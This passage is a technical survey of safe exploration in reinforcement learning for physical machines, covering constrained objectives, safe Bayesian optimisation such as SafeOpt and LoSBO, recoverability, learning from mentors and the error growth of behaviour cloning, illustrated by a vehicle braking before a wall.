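# Collecting training data safely in the real world: limits on exploration, learning from human operators, verified fallback controllers and simulation

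## Why data about danger is hard to collect

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Engineers apply it to robots, vehicles and engines, where a good control rule is often hard to write by hand. On physical equipment, some of the agent's errors break machines or hurt people, so research on safe exploration looks for ways to keep the trials harmless. Much of that research is about how to get examples of danger for the agent to learn from.

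A system learns to recognise danger from examples such as collisions, falls and, above all, the moments just before them. An agent that cannot yet recognise danger can get these examples only by risking an accident. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) write in *Learning to be Safe* that "learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states", before proposing a way round the problem.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to run a single-cylinder engine whose fuel ignites without a spark, on a test bench at RWTH Aachen University. One unsuitable input can severely damage such an engine, and nobody knew the limits of safe operation beforehand. The team therefore first ran a separate measurement routine, which started from a stable setting, moved outwards in small steps, and recorded where the pressure in the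 cylinder rose too fast or the engine misfired. The routine had to cross the limit repeatedly to locate it, because combustion is noisy and a single crossing is weak evidence. This took 68,000 combustion cycles. Early in the agent's training, in one class of operating conditions, 88.5% of the actions it selected lay outside the area marked as safe, and a monitor replaced them before they reached the engine. After 27,000 cycles the share was 12.9%. The team let the agent exceed the limits slightly because the limits were conservative.

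Data about danger is easy to collect when failures do little harm. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, had a small drone fly in random straight lines until it hit something, 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. They labelled the first images of each flight as safe and the last ones as dangerous, and trained a network to tell them apart. In a corridor with glass doors, the drone then flew 27.9 m on average before a collision, compared with 3.1 m for a method based on estimated depth and 84.0 m for human pilots. Recordings of human pilots could not have supplied the crashes, because people do not fly drones into obstacles they can avoid. The researchers could crash the drone repeatedly because its hull was cheap and replaceable, but nobody can run the same experiment with a bus or a patient.

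### The basic terms, and a vehicle in front of a wall

In a simple example, a vehicle is driving straight at a wall. Its state s describes its situation at one moment and consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. At each moment it takes an action a, which is either to brake or to keep its speed. A policy π is the rule that the agent, here the vehicle, uses to choose an action in each state. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, to learn from them.

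A vehicle that drives toward a wall at v = 10 m/s and can brake at b = 5 m/s² needs v²/(2b) = 10 m to stop. The failure set F contains the states that the vehicle must never enter, which here are those where it has hit the wall, so its distance to the wall is d ≤ 0. The recoverable set Ω contains the states from which some available controller can keep the vehicle out of F for good, which here means every state with d greater than v²/(2b). *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the same two sets for systems in general.

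Most of the trouble comes from the region between the two sets. When the vehicle is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, a sensor that detects only contact would show nothing wrong. Yet even with full braking from there, the vehicle hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. The action that made the collision unavoidable came earlier, while the vehicle was still more than 10 m away.

A safety model is a learned predictor of whether a state or action will lead to failure. The version of Srinivasan and colleagues, which they call a safety critic, estimates the chance of future failure if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards:

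Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a factor just below 1 that gives distant failures less weight. For the vehicle at 12 m, the value is 0 if it brakes at once and keeps braking. If it keeps its speed for half a second, it has 7 m left, contact is certain, and the value is close to 1.

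The formula also shows exactly why the problem is circular, since every value above zero traces back to some state where I(s) = 1. If no run in the data ends in contact, a prediction of zero everywhere fits the data perfectly, and the model will rate a full-speed approach at 3 m as harmless. Adding a thousand runs in which the vehicle brakes at 30 m does not help if the only thing recorded is whether contact occurred. If the data also include where the vehicle stopped, a model can work out the stopping distance from those same runs, provided the brakes work the same near the wall as far from it. On a wet road, where b falls to 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 12.5 m, but a model fitted on dry days would rate 11 m as safe.

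### Harm during collection and harm after deployment

A learning system can do damage both while it gathers data and later, when people rely on the finished policy, but research has often measured only the later damage. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the reward and cost of the final policy, while an alternative measure averages the cost over all of training and so includes accidents that happen during training.

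A policy can be safe by the end of training even if it committed many violations while learning. Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car to reach a goal, and in a second task to circle a track, without hitting walls or pillars. One algorithm received no safety signal except that each violation ended the run. Its total number of violations rose and then levelled off as it learned to avoid them, so inspecting only the late policy would have missed most of them. With a filter that simulated the consequences of each proposed action before allowing it, the same algorithm had no violations in five repetitions of each task. Violations in a simulator do no real damage, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected the difference to matter more because they foresaw a shift from simulated training to training in the real world. OpenAI released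 the *Safety Gym* test environments with that work in 2019, and described the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Reducing harm during training may increase harm after deployment. A vehicle that never comes within 30 m of a wall during training avoids collisions, but its safety model remains untested at shorter distances. If a pedestrian later steps out 11 m ahead, the model has to extrapolate from data collected at 30 m or more.

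### An average limit or an absolute one

How much risk data collection may involve depends on what "safe" means, and researchers use two quite different definitions. Both start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent's task in terms of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c for undesirable events and a budget β, and limits the expected total cost of a run:

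E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ β

A hard constraint demands that the system stay out of the failure set at every moment with probability 1:

Pr[s ∉ F at all times] = 1

Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for safe exploration. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety guarantees in three levels. Hard constraints are the strongest, followed by constraints that hold with a stated probability, and then by limits on expected cost, which only encourage safety.

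Suppose a constraint allows an average of 0.01 wall contacts per run. Over 10,000 training runs, the vehicle may hit the wall about 100 times and still comply. If every run has a 1% chance of contact, the chance of at least one contact in the first hundred runs is 63%. Those collisions, each recorded with the approach that led to it, can be used to train a safety model. The hard constraint permits no contacts, so a vehicle that complies with it records no collisions, and knowledge of the wall must come from near misses, physics or somebody else's accidents.

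Safety claims in this literature therefore need careful reading. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its constraint holds with high probability in all training episodes at once, and states that this constraint is on expected cost. The average cost is therefore very likely to stay within budget, but any single run may still exceed it. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, an established algorithm designed to keep to a cost budget had the most violations of any method on one task and the second most on the other, though it had not finished learning when the methods were compared.

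*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues against any positive budget. A designer who sets β above zero has to choose a level of "acceptable risk", and in practice tends to tune it until learning works, so β becomes a setting of the algorithm rather than a statement about safety. The paper proposes a budget of exactly zero, which is equivalent to the hard constraint when costs are never negative. This is a sound objection to how the limit is specified, but specifying a budget of zero does not guarantee training without failures. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports failures during training even with the threshold of its safety model at 0, mainly because the model's estimates are poor in the early stages. This is the circular problem again, since the agent most needs the safety model at that stage.

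*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two definitions by choosing the cost so that a limit on its average implies a limit on the probability of any failure. For a run of 100 time steps and a tolerated failure probability of 0.01, each step in contact with the wall has a cost of 0.9999 and each safe step has a cost of −0.0001. A run without contact then totals −0.01. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of contact steps is at most 0.01, so the probability of any contact is also at most 0.01, though not necessarily zero. The converse does not hold, because a rare contact that lasts several steps can exceed the cost limit even when the probability of contact is within its limit.

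Absolute guarantees hold only under their assumptions. Oh and colleagues prove that training stays safe if every run starts in the recoverable set, the dynamics do not change, and the filter that corrects the agent's actions is perfect. If a proof assumes a braking deceleration of b = 5 m/s², the vehicle may begin braking 11 m from the wall. On the wet road, where it brakes less strongly, it then hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

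### Where the data can come from

An early statement of the whole problem appeared in Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Common exploration rules, they observed, pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising, and make no attempt to avoid disaster. Designers could get by with hand-written safeguards, such as a helicopter that climbs whenever it comes too near the ground, as long as few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them. For everything else the paper listed six approaches:

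- risk-sensitive criteria, which train the agent to avoid very bad outcomes instead of maximising its average reward;
- demonstrations by experts, which give the agent a reasonable policy to start from and reduce how far it must stray;
- simulated exploration, with more cautious behaviour afterwards in the real world;
- bounded exploration, in which the agent moves freely inside a region where even its worst action does limited or reversible harm;
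- oversight by a trusted policy, so that the agent may dive towards the ground only while that policy could still pull out;
- human oversight of risky actions, which runs into trouble when the actions come too often or too fast for a person to judge.

The first of these changes what the agent aims for and supplies no data. The others give five sources of data for the vehicle and its wall. In exploration within known-safe conditions, the vehicle tests its brakes only where it has room to stop on the worst plausible road, or at 2 m/s, where it needs 0.4 m. Demonstrations and operating records provide the runs of human drivers and the logs of past accidents, so that the agent need not repeat them. Interventions come from an operator who watches the learned policy drive and, when contact looks likely, takes over or blocks a command before it takes effect. The learned policy can also drive behind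 a fallback or a filter. A fallback is a simple controller that is ready to brake, as in the Simplex architecture from control engineering, while a filter alters any command that would take the vehicle out of the recoverable set. In simulation, the vehicle can hit the wall any number of times, but what it learns applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the simulated brakes resemble the real ones.

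Robots that learned on real hardware in 2025 and 2026 combine several of these approaches. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which used 16 two-armed robots, start from a pretrained policy and improve it with the robots' own attempts and human corrections. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses training fleets of up to 96 robots without additional expert supervision of actions. Amin and colleagues still need people to label results, step in and reset the scene. They describe their system's exploration as "largely greedy", meaning that it mostly repeats what already seems to work.

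## What an agent can learn without leaving known-safe conditions

The routine that mapped the Aachen test engine had to cross the limit of safe operation to find it. Safe Bayesian optimisation methods try to approach such a limit without crossing it. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation looks for the best setting of an expensive experiment in few trials, using a statistical model of the results so far to choose each new trial. The safe version also requires every trial to be safe, including the final choice. Sui and colleagues introduced its best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, in 2015. Researchers have since applied SafeOpt and its variants to robots and deep brain stimulation, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) note in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, a thorough criticism of how people use the algorithm.

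### How SafeOpt widens the set of permitted settings

Let x be a setting, such as a controller parameter, that stays fixed during one trial, and let f(x) be the outcome. The function f is unknown, and each trial gives only a noisy measurement of f(x). A setting is safe if f(x) ≥ h, where h is a safety threshold. The experimenter must supply at least one setting known to be safe, because otherwise even the first trial could be unsafe. SafeOpt then repeats four steps.

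It first fits a Gaussian process to the readings. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the outcomes at any finite number of settings have a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), fixes how strongly the outcomes at two settings go together, and it usually falls as the settings move apart. If y lists the readings so far and σₙ² is the variance of the noise, the model's estimate for any setting x, and the variance of that estimate, are

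μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

K contains the kernel values between pairs of settings already tried, k(x) contains the kernel values between those settings and x, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty σ is small near a setting already tried and grows with distance from it.

The second step turns this into a lower confidence bound, ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), and an upper one, u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). A larger β makes the bounds wider and more conservative.

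In the third step the safe set grows. A new setting x′ joins it if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two settings and L is the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outcome can change: f never differs by more than L · d(x, x′) between x and x′.

Finally, SafeOpt chooses the next trial from the permitted settings that might be the best and those where a good reading would let new settings into the safe set. It tries the one with the widest gap between its bounds. As *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out, the safe set therefore expands in all directions, even those already known to hold no improvement. This is wasteful for tuning a controller but useful for finding where danger begins, since the algorithm also surveys parts of the border that offer no reward.

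### The braking vehicle, with three values of L

Suppose the vehicle always approaches the wall at 10 m/s and starts to brake x metres from it. The outcome f(x) is the number of metres left when it stops, and the threshold is h = 0. The true function is f(x) = x − 10, where a negative value means the vehicle needed that many more metres to stop before the wall. The experimenter does not know this function but has tried x = 20 and measured 10 m, with an error of at most 0.5 m, so the lower bound on f(20) is 9.5 m.

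With L = 1, the rule permits every x′ for which 9.5 − (20 − x′) ≥ 0, so the vehicle may brake as late as 10.5 m from the wall on its second trial. With L = 2, it may brake no later than 15.25 m from the wall. If the readings happen to be exact, a trial at 15.25 m allows the next at 12.88 m, then 11.69 m, and so on towards 10.5 m. Each trial multiplies the remaining distance to 10.5 m by 1 − 1/L, so an L that is too high requires more trials. With L = 10, ten trials bring the braking point only to 13.8 m.

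With L = 0.5, the rule permits x = 1 immediately. SafeOpt may well try this setting next, because it prefers uncertain settings, which tend to lie at the edge of the permitted range. If it does, the vehicle hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s. The first reading could not have revealed the mistake, and the guarantee depends on the assumed constant being right.

In this example the constant follows from geometry, because braking one metre later always leaves one metre less. In most settings it is harder to determine. Suppose instead that the vehicle always brakes 20 m from the wall and its speed v varies, so that f(v) = 20 − v²/10. In trials at up to 5 m/s, the outcome falls by no more than 1 m for each extra metre per second. Someone who takes L = 1 from those trials will permit 22 m/s, although the true limit is about 14 m/s. A vehicle travelling at 22 m/s when it brakes will hit the wall at about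 17 m/s.

The outcome also has to be a graded margin, such as the metres left before contact. If the only record is whether contact occurred, f jumps at the limit and no finite L describes it. Conditions have to stay the same between trials too, because a reading from a dry road overstates the margin on a wet one even if L is correct.

Dropping L does not remove the problem. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) introduced a popular variant that permits a setting whenever the Gaussian process alone puts its lower bound above the threshold. The kernel's length scale, the distance over which outcomes stay similar, then replaces L as the assumption about how quickly outcomes can change. An example is a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, a prior mean of zero, a prior standard deviation of 10 m, a noise of 0.25 m and β = 2, given the single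 reading at 20 m. With a length scale of 5 m, the lower bound stays positive down to about 17.6 m. With a length scale of 40 m, it stays positive down to about 1.1 m.

### The bounds that people use in practice

SafeOpt's proof of safety needs the confidence bounds to hold for all settings and all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Fiedler and colleagues derive a valid width from earlier results:

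β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

R describes the size of the noise, and λ is the noise variance that the model assumes. B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel can build. The norm roughly measures how sharply f varies, relative to that kernel. If the norm is 10, β must be above 10 for the guarantee to hold. Published implementations have mostly set β to 2, 3 or 4, which gives up the guarantee.

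To see whether this matters, the team generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each. The last column below shows how good the final setting was, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the true optimum is 100%.

| Basis of the safety test | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
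|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69% |
| Lipschitz constant and noise limit only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.90% |

The usual shortcut was safe on most functions but very unsafe on a few, and a user cannot tell in advance which kind an unknown plant is. Using the correct norm removed the violations, but in 30% of the runs the bounds were so wide that exploration never began. Nobody knows how to derive the norm from what engineers normally know about a machine, either. In a short version for control engineers, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of algorithms that depend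 on the norm.

Their remedy is LoSBO, the algorithm in the last row of the table. It permits x′ if y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where y is the reading at x and E is the largest possible measurement error. Any permitted setting is safe because f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. This is the same arithmetic as for the wall, and it holds with certainty if L and E are right. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose among the permitted settings, so a poor model can waste trials but cannot cause a violation. Unlike SafeOpt, LoSBO has no proof that exploration will eventually be thorough. Its results in the table are also good partly because the experimenters computed L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do with a real plant.

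Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm it replaces. They also observe that functions tend to vary most sharply in the unsafe region, where no safe trial can measure them. In their example, a system multiplies any deviation by a number *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the deviation dies away, but with *a* = 1.0001 it grows about 22,000-fold in 100,000 steps.

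They therefore estimate the norm from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far, computes the norm of each, and uses a high value from that range. With their experimental parameters, the theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that a whole series of trials has about an 89% probability of staying safe. It also assumes that the norms of the real function and the random ones come from the same distribution, which they admit nobody can arrange in practice. *PACSBO* (2024), an earlier attempt, assumed instead that the random functions have a larger norm on average than the real one. So each proposal replaces an unverifiable number with another assumption. I think the Lipschitz constant is better here, because an engineer can at least argue about whether a steering response could change that fast.

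Tests on real machines have gone well so far. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a test track, at up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 m of its planned path and, after a simulated sideways jolt of 1 m, swing round no faster than 0.2 radians per second. It broke neither limit in 15 laps with one adjustable parameter and 13 with three, and its tracking score improved by 70% and 28% respectively. The team set the Lipschitz constants using expert judgement and simulation. For the swing limit, they used 1.5 on the car, half the value in their simulation study. A SafeOpt variant also had no violations in the simulations, so the tests do not show that the new rule prevented violations. In addition, 28 laps without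 a violation are compatible with a failure rate of several per cent.

Measurement noise can also invalidate the bounds. In simulations in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), classic algorithms tried unsafe settings when the noise varied with the setting and sometimes caused very large measurement errors. The paper's own method stayed safe in those simulations and then safely tuned a controller for a Franka robot arm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) reports tuning a controller for a real pendulum balanced on a rotating arm without a violation. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), however, most applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often voids the guarantee even if the resulting behaviour is cautious.

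### Being able to come back

Each trial so far has begun with the vehicle back at its starting point. But a robot exploring terrain has to start each trial where the last one ended, so it may get stuck in a state that is otherwise harmless.

Theories of exploration in reinforcement learning commonly avoid this difficulty by assuming ergodicity, meaning that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They instead require the agent to explore only in ways that preserve its ability to return. Their algorithm maximises an exploration bonus over only a subset of the policies that meet this requirement, so the agent may miss some safe exploration.

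An explorer needs to stay in the recoverable set and also be able to return, because neither condition guarantees the other. A vehicle without a reverse gear that has stopped 3 m from the wall is still in the recoverable set, since it will never hit the wall, but it cannot back up to explore elsewhere. A vehicle that bumps the wall gently and backs away meets the return condition, even though it has entered the failure set.

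*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta and colleagues, 2016) combined them. A Gaussian process estimates which states are safe, and the agent visits a state only if it can get there and back safely. In a test on a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars with a crater, a simulated rover explored the ground around the crater without trying to enter it, and covered over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return condition soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target. Another version kept the return condition but ignored the safety estimates and treated every state as reachable. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) extends the idea to systems with continuous, non-linear motion, again with a known Lipschitz constant. Barrier functions and learned filters apply a related test to each action.

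### Safe regions on the far side of uncertain ones

An agent that stays within known-safe conditions can never reach some safe settings, however long it explores. For example, moderate brake pressure might stop a vehicle before it hits a wall, higher pressure might lock the wheels so that it slides into the wall, and still higher pressure might trigger an anti-lock system that gives the shortest stop. An agent that starts at moderate pressure will never find this best setting, because it would have to try the unsafe pressures in between.

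This follows from SafeOpt's expansion rule. If the rule permits x′ based on a reading at x, it also permits every setting on the straight line between them, because those are closer to x. So if L is correct and any setting on that line is unsafe, the rule cannot permit x′ from that reading. The rule can also block a passage that is safe. With an error limit of 0.5 m and exact readings, it admits only settings where the vehicle stops with at least 0.5 m to spare, so it never crosses a stretch where the margin is 0.3 m.

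Researchers therefore pursue a more limited goal, which *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes as finding the best setting within the largest safe set that the agent can reach from its starting point. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that its algorithm explores almost all of this set, and that the agent could get no further even with perfect knowledge of f. To cross a gap, the agent needs outside help, such as data that someone else collected on the far side or a fallback controller that can abort a trial.

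A successful run of SafeOpt therefore produces many readings near the limit and none beyond it, so a safety model trained on them still has to extrapolate to predict what happens after the wheels lock.

### Agents that must try everything

An agent could be designed to avoid such gaps by finding the best policy whatever the world is like. Theorists call an agent asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of some broad class, its performance approaches the best possible as time passes. Such agents exist in theory, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) constructs one for all computable environments, provided that the agent plans over a bounded horizon.

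Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an asymptotically optimal agent has to try everything infinitely often. Every conceivable event therefore eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. This includes the agent's own destruction, so in a world with traps the agent ends up either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself, which they call incapacitated.

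No matter how often the vehicle has found walls to be solid, its experience so far also fits a computable world that is the same except that the next wall gives way and has something valuable behind it. An agent that never tests that wall is not optimal in that world.

The theorem assumes that the environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that recognised such an offer could stop exploring. It also gives no time by which the disaster must happen. Most importantly, it applies to agents that must succeed in a very broad class of worlds. An agent that assumes a Lipschitz constant, as SafeOpt does, rules out worlds in which outcomes change abruptly, so it has no reason to test for them. That assumption may be wrong, but an agent that assumes almost nothing cannot learn safely.

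### The price of a strict limit

Learning also takes more data when the finished policy may not exceed its limit at all. In a constrained Markov decision process, a relaxed requirement lets the final policy overshoot the limit by a small amount ε, while a strict one allows no overshoot. Both let it fall short of the best reward by ε. For S states, A actions and runs of H steps, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, as

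relaxed: S·A·H³/ε²

strict: S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²)

The relaxed problem is no harder than learning without any constraint, but the strict one needs (H/ζ)² times as many samples, where ζ is the margin by which the most cautious policy stays within the limit. If the limited quantity can range from 0 to 100 over a run (H = 100), the factor is 100 when the most cautious policy stays 10 below the limit and 10,000 when it stays only 1 below.

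The ζ² comes from the safety margin the learner needs. To be sure of meeting the limit despite errors in its estimates, the learner aims for a limit that is tighter by Δ. If rewards and costs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it can meet this tighter limit by following the most cautious policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time, which reduces its reward by up to Δ/ζ. That loss has to stay below ε, so Δ can be at most εζ. The estimates must therefore be accurate to within εζ, and since errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, the learner needs about 1/(εζ)² samples.

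Better algorithms cannot remove the 1/ζ² factor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani et al., 2022) proves a lower bound for the strict problem that contains this factor and matches the paper's own algorithm. The factor also appears in the sample bound for tasks that go on indefinitely in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025).

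All these results concern the finished policy, and the learner may break the limit while it collects samples. If every trial must also be safe, the agent cannot go beyond its reachable safe set, however many samples it collects.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent that can ask a competent mentor for help does not have to try dangerous actions to learn what they do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut et al., 2024) models this situation. At each of T time steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what the mentor's own policy would do. Each step's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step. The agent tries to maximise its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, which is the product of the payoffs from all steps, including those taken while learning.

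Because the payoffs are multiplied together, small differences per step compound. Over 1,000 steps, a mentor with a payoff of 0.99999 per step survives with a probability of 99%, while an agent with 0.9999 survives with a probability of 90%. The goal is for this gap to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, while the number of questions the agent asks grows more slowly than T. If questions grew with the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the share of steps on which it asks a person would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

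This avoids the trap theorem because the agent only has to do nearly as well as the mentor, who may be far from optimal and whose policy may never go near the wall. But matching the mentor means little if the mentor is unsafe. When the mentor's chance of survival falls towards zero over a long period, the performance gap between them closes even if the agent has learned nothing. The agent can come to ask rarely only if the mentor's answer in one situation is informative about others. For example, an agent that has seen the mentor brake at 15 m on a dry road still has to ask when it first encounters ice.

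## Learning from demonstrations and operating records

The mentor in the last example answers questions while the agent works. Many machines already have human operators, and recording their daily work provides the same kind of answers without putting anyone at extra risk. A demonstration is a recording of a human operator doing the task, including the states seen and the actions taken.

### Behaviour cloning

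Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. For the vehicle, a recorder might store its distance from the wall, its speed and the driver's braking ten times a second. Given N such pairs of a state sᵢ and an action aᵢ, training looks for the policy with the smallest average squared error:

L(π) = (1/N) Σ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

If the driver chooses from a short list, such as braking or keeping speed, engineers usually minimise the log loss instead, where π(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action:

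L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

This requires no reward and no trials. The resulting policy returns an action for every state, including states that no driver entered. The squared error also depends only on the size of a mistake. Braking 1 m/s² too weakly adds the same amount to the loss at 60 m from the wall as at 11 m, where it makes the vehicle hit the wall.

### Why small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a cloned policy's loss of performance can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a run has T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs.

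Until its first error, the clone passes through the same states as the expert, so ε describes it well. After an error it may be in a state that appears in no demonstration, and the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. If εₜ is the probability of a first error at step t, the expected extra cost is at most

Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ ≤ T · Tε = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10. If each error affected only the step where it occurred, the total would be Tε = 0.1. The total reaches the bound when all the errors fall on the first step, where the clone then has a 10% chance of ruining all 100 steps. If the errors are spread evenly over the run, the total is about 5.

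Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction problem in which this happens. The program predicts each item from the one before, and during use it must rely on its own previous prediction. Their formula for that problem gives about 4.7 mistakes per run at the same ε and T. They also show that the number of mistakes grows only linearly with T when an expert could easily repair any single mistake and ε is measured in the states that the learned policy itself visits. Ordinary demonstrations do not contain those states, so their algorithm, DAgger, has the expert label them.

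### When the growth is slower, and when it is much faster

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic growth largely comes from how earlier work measured and trained the policy. They consider the probability p that an expert's run contains at least one state where the clone would act differently. The clone's own run has the same probability of departing from the expert, because the two runs are identical up to the first difference. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the clone's expected reward is therefore at most R·p below the expert's.

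For the vehicle with R = 100, a p of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1. An ε of 0.001 per step allows p to be as large as 0.1, which brings back the figure of 10. So the old bound stands, and what matters is how fast p falls as demonstrations accumulate. Minimising the log loss selects the policy under which the complete recordings are most probable. For n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate policies, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

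8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

T does not appear in this expression. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the loss grows linearly.

The result holds only if the expert's policy is deterministic and among the candidates. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If it has a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with T and the quadratic growth returns. If the expert acts partly at random, the bound on the loss shrinks only as 1/√n.

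Continuous actions cause a different difficulty. A clone that brakes at 4.99 m/s² when the driver brakes at 5.00 is imitating very well, but if it never matches the driver exactly, p is 1 and the bound is useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove, in a simple case, that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact samples to within about 1/n and still expect its estimate to be inexact at every other point.

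The size of the deviation then matters, and so does whether it grows. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the machine settles down by itself after a disturbance and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Even so, for any method that produces a similarly simple policy, the error during use on at least one of them is at least a constant times 1.05^T · εₙ, up to a ceiling. T is the number of steps, and εₙ is the best achievable order of error on the expert's own states. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A steering policy that enlarged every deviation by 5% per step would turn 1 cm into 1.3 m after 100 steps.

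In the proof, the learner faces one of two possible machines, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own machine stable but would destabilise the other machine, and there are too few demonstrations to show which machine is the real one. Doing nothing would keep either machine stable but would imitate the expert poorly. Any simple policy that imitates well therefore amplifies its own errors on one of the two machines. If the learner knew how the machine responds to its actions, it could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the machine stable.

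| Assumptions | Worst-case growth with T |
|---|---|
| A fixed rate ε of wrong actions on the expert's states (Ross and Bagnell) | T² |
| Exact actions can be learned; deterministic expert among the candidates; shared parameters; log loss (Foster and colleagues) | T, or none if the total reward is bounded |
| Continuous actions; unknown but stable machine; smooth policy without memory (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Exponential |
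| As above, but the machine may be unstable without control (Simchowitz and colleagues) | Exponential for every method that uses only the demonstrations |

The exponential result describes a worst case. When Foster and colleagues cloned an expert that controlled a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, the loss relative to the total reward did not grow with the length of the run. An engineer cannot determine from either theorem which case a particular vehicle resembles.

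### What a careful driver leaves out

Even a perfect clone of the driver would provide no information about late braking. Suppose the driver always travels at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² when the wall is 25 m away, and stops 15 m from it. The recordings then contain no state at 10 m/s closer than 25 m to the wall, and no state at any speed closer than 15 m.

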